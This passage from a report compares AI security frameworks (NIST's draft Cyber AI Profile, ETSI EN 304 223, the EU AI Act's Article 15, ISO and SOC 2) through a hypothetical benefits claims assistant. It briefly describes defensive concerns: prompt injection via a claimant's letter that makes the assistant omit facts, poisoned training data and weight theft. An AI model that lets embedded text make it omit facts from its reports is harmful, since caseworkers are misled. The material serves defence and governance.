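A vendor that answers "no" to the last question may still be a reasonable choice, but the agency should record the model as "not tested". The agency also needs contract terms, because an audit report doesn't oblige the vendor to warn customers about a later compromise. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

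### NIST's draft profile for any organisation

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary and separate from the Risk Management Framework that federal agencies follow. It groups the results a security programme should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies it to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

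The draft Profile covers securing AI systems, which matters most for model compromise, as well as using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues accept that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and can be hard to mitigate. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the draft's advice includes adding models, keys, agents and their permissions to the inventory, giving AI systems their own credentials, keeping tested backups of critical AI assets, and deciding in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy. The Profile doesn't prescribe how to do any of this, and NIST points to its planned SP 800-53 overlays for that guidance.

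NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), published for a working session in April, proposed dropping the priority levels given to each outcome. It argued that priorities differ between, say, a hospital and a shop, and would soon become outdated. That is reasonable, but a small company with no AI specialist would lose its only indication of where to start. NIST also considered a scale showing how far AI changes each outcome from ordinary security practice. This would have helped such a company more than either keeping or dropping the priority levels, since it could leave most of its programme alone and work on the few places where AI makes a substantial difference.

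A second dispute is over the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where its writers found nothing specific to AI. NIST gives the example of encryption, which works the same way on model weights as on any other stored data. Commenters replied that the phrase could hide differences, because standard controls don't fully deal with prompt attacks, extraction or poisoned training data.

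NIST's preferred replacement says that no AI-specific considerations were identified and that the existing programme is sufficient. An alternative would have reminded organisations to check that their safeguards cover AI components, their connections and their outputs. The alternative seems safer, because a company could read "sufficient" and never extend its integrity checks to the model weights.

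NIST planned to release a fuller public draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026. In August, its web page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the Profile as a draft. Although the Profile has no legal force, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat it as a benchmark for reasonable security.

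### The British code and the European standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April, with 13 principles and, by ETSI's count (2025), 72 more detailed ones. In December it became a European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard is based on the British code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption makes it a national standard in each country, but not a law.

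ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns duties by role. An organisation that adapts a model counts as a developer, and one that deploys it counts as a system operator. The agency that runs the claims assistant would be both, because it also fine-tuned the model. It would also be a data custodian, because it controls the case notes.

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. Several requirements match work in the federal process. Organisations must keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, and limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. They must also test before deployment, log system and user actions, and maintain tested plans for incidents and recovery. Developers must release hashes of model components they share.

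Two other requirements would be particularly useful for the claims assistant. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protective measures. This would apply to the base model, whose training data is largely unknown. And if developers can't resolve a threat, operators must tell the people who use the system about it. Caseworkers would learn that a claimant's letter can make the assistant leave facts out of a summary, which would give them a reason to open the letter.

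The standard is weaker on the work most likely to expose a poisoned model. It requires operators to keep logs, but only recommends that they analyse them for signs of poisoning and monitor the model's performance over time. It also only recommends independent security testers, an audit log of changes to system instructions and the ability to restore a known good state. An organisation could conform without anyone looking at the logs, so a buyer who requires conformity should make these recommendations mandatory in the contract. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives assessors a method for checking conformity.

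British organisations have binding duties as well. The claims assistant processes personal data, so data protection law would require a British operator to secure it. The operator would normally have to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, flaws in the model and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't named, but it reasonably fits the description of inputs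 designed to make the model err.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. A European version of the claims assistant might be exempt, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, unless they profile people. The agency would have to document why the exemption applied. The exemption would be hard to justify if caseworkers usually accepted the assistant's summary without reading the letter, since the model would then be influencing the decision.

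The Act requires the provider to comply with Article 15. The provider is normally whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that built the claims assistant from an open-weight model would be the provider. An agency that bought a finished system would usually be a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. ETSI points out that an operator can become a provider by changing a system, so a buyer should take legal advice before fine-tuning it.

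Article 15 doesn't set a test or a pass mark. Under the Act, harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have that status, since its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation. A provider can still use the standard as evidence of good practice.

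A binding duty also doesn't guarantee an outside check. The provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. An ISO certificate is voluntary but requires an external auditor, so certification and self-assessment could support each other.

### Where each task lands

The table shows where a team would do each part of the federal work. It covers the EU duties for high-risk systems only.

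| Task | Cyber AI Profile | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | SOC 2 | AI Controls Matrix | UK code and ETSI standard | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary; draft | Certifiable | Voluntary; accountant's opinion | Voluntary; self-assessed or externally assessed | Voluntary; assessors can check conformity | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **Boundary** | Inventory of models, keys, agents and data | Scope that the organisation chooses | Management's description of the system | Depends on the provider's role | Inventory of assets and connections | The AI system and its intended purpose |
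| **Threat model** | AI attacks added to vulnerability management | Organisation's risk assessment, with ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance | Management's risk assessment | List of AI risks, including adversarial attacks | Required; should include poisoning | Article 15 names the main attacks |
| **Risk rating** | AI risks added to statements of risk appetite | Organisation's own criteria | No fixed scale | Likelihood and impact | No fixed scale | Use determines "high-risk" status; provider then assesses the risks |
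| **Controls** | Outcomes, with no fixed method | Organisation's choice, compared with the standards' lists | Company's own, judged against the criteria | Controls in 18 domains | Requirements and recommendations by role | Measures appropriate to the risk |
| **Testing** | No fixed method | Internal audit, then a certifier's sample | Accountant tests the controls | Independent assessment each year | Required before deployment | Provider tests before release |
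| **Acceptance** | Organisation decides who accepts | Risk owners | Management | Management decides how to treat findings | Operator, within its risk tolerance | Provider judges the remaining risk and signs a declaration |
| **Monitoring** | New monitoring for actions by AI | Organisation's own measures; yearly visits | Type 2 covers a past period | Reassessment after significant changes | Logs required; analysis recommended | Automatic logs and a monitoring plan |
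| **Response** | Criteria for sorting AI incidents | Incident controls | Incident criteria | Incident management domain | Tested incident and recovery plans | Serious incidents reported, usually within 15 days |

The response row does not show that the rules differ in what triggers a report. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The theft of a copy of the weights might not qualify, even though it would be a model compromise. An organisation should therefore write its own definition of an incident and use the legal one only to decide whom to notify.

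For most organisations outside the federal system, the practical choice is to take the list of tasks from the ETSI standard and use ISO/IEC 27001 to make sure they are done. The ETSI standard is free and deals specifically with models, while the ISO standard involves regular audits. Neither includes a signed decision about an individual system, as the federal process does, so the organisation has to add that itself.

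### How many organisations do this work

There is little public evidence, and much of it comes from companies that sell security services. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security advice, reported that 64% of respondents' organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The figure is generous, because a "process" could be anything from a vendor questionnaire to weeks of attacks on the model.

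For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving AI models or applications, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure covers only about 78 organisations, all of them breached, so it can't show how common such controls are elsewhere. IBM also sells security products, so it has an interest in the finding.

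Both surveys rely on what organisations say about themselves. Neither figure shows how many organisations check their weights when a server loads them, test for prompt injection or keep a clean model to restore. A buyer who wants to know whether a vendor does these things will have to ask for evidence.
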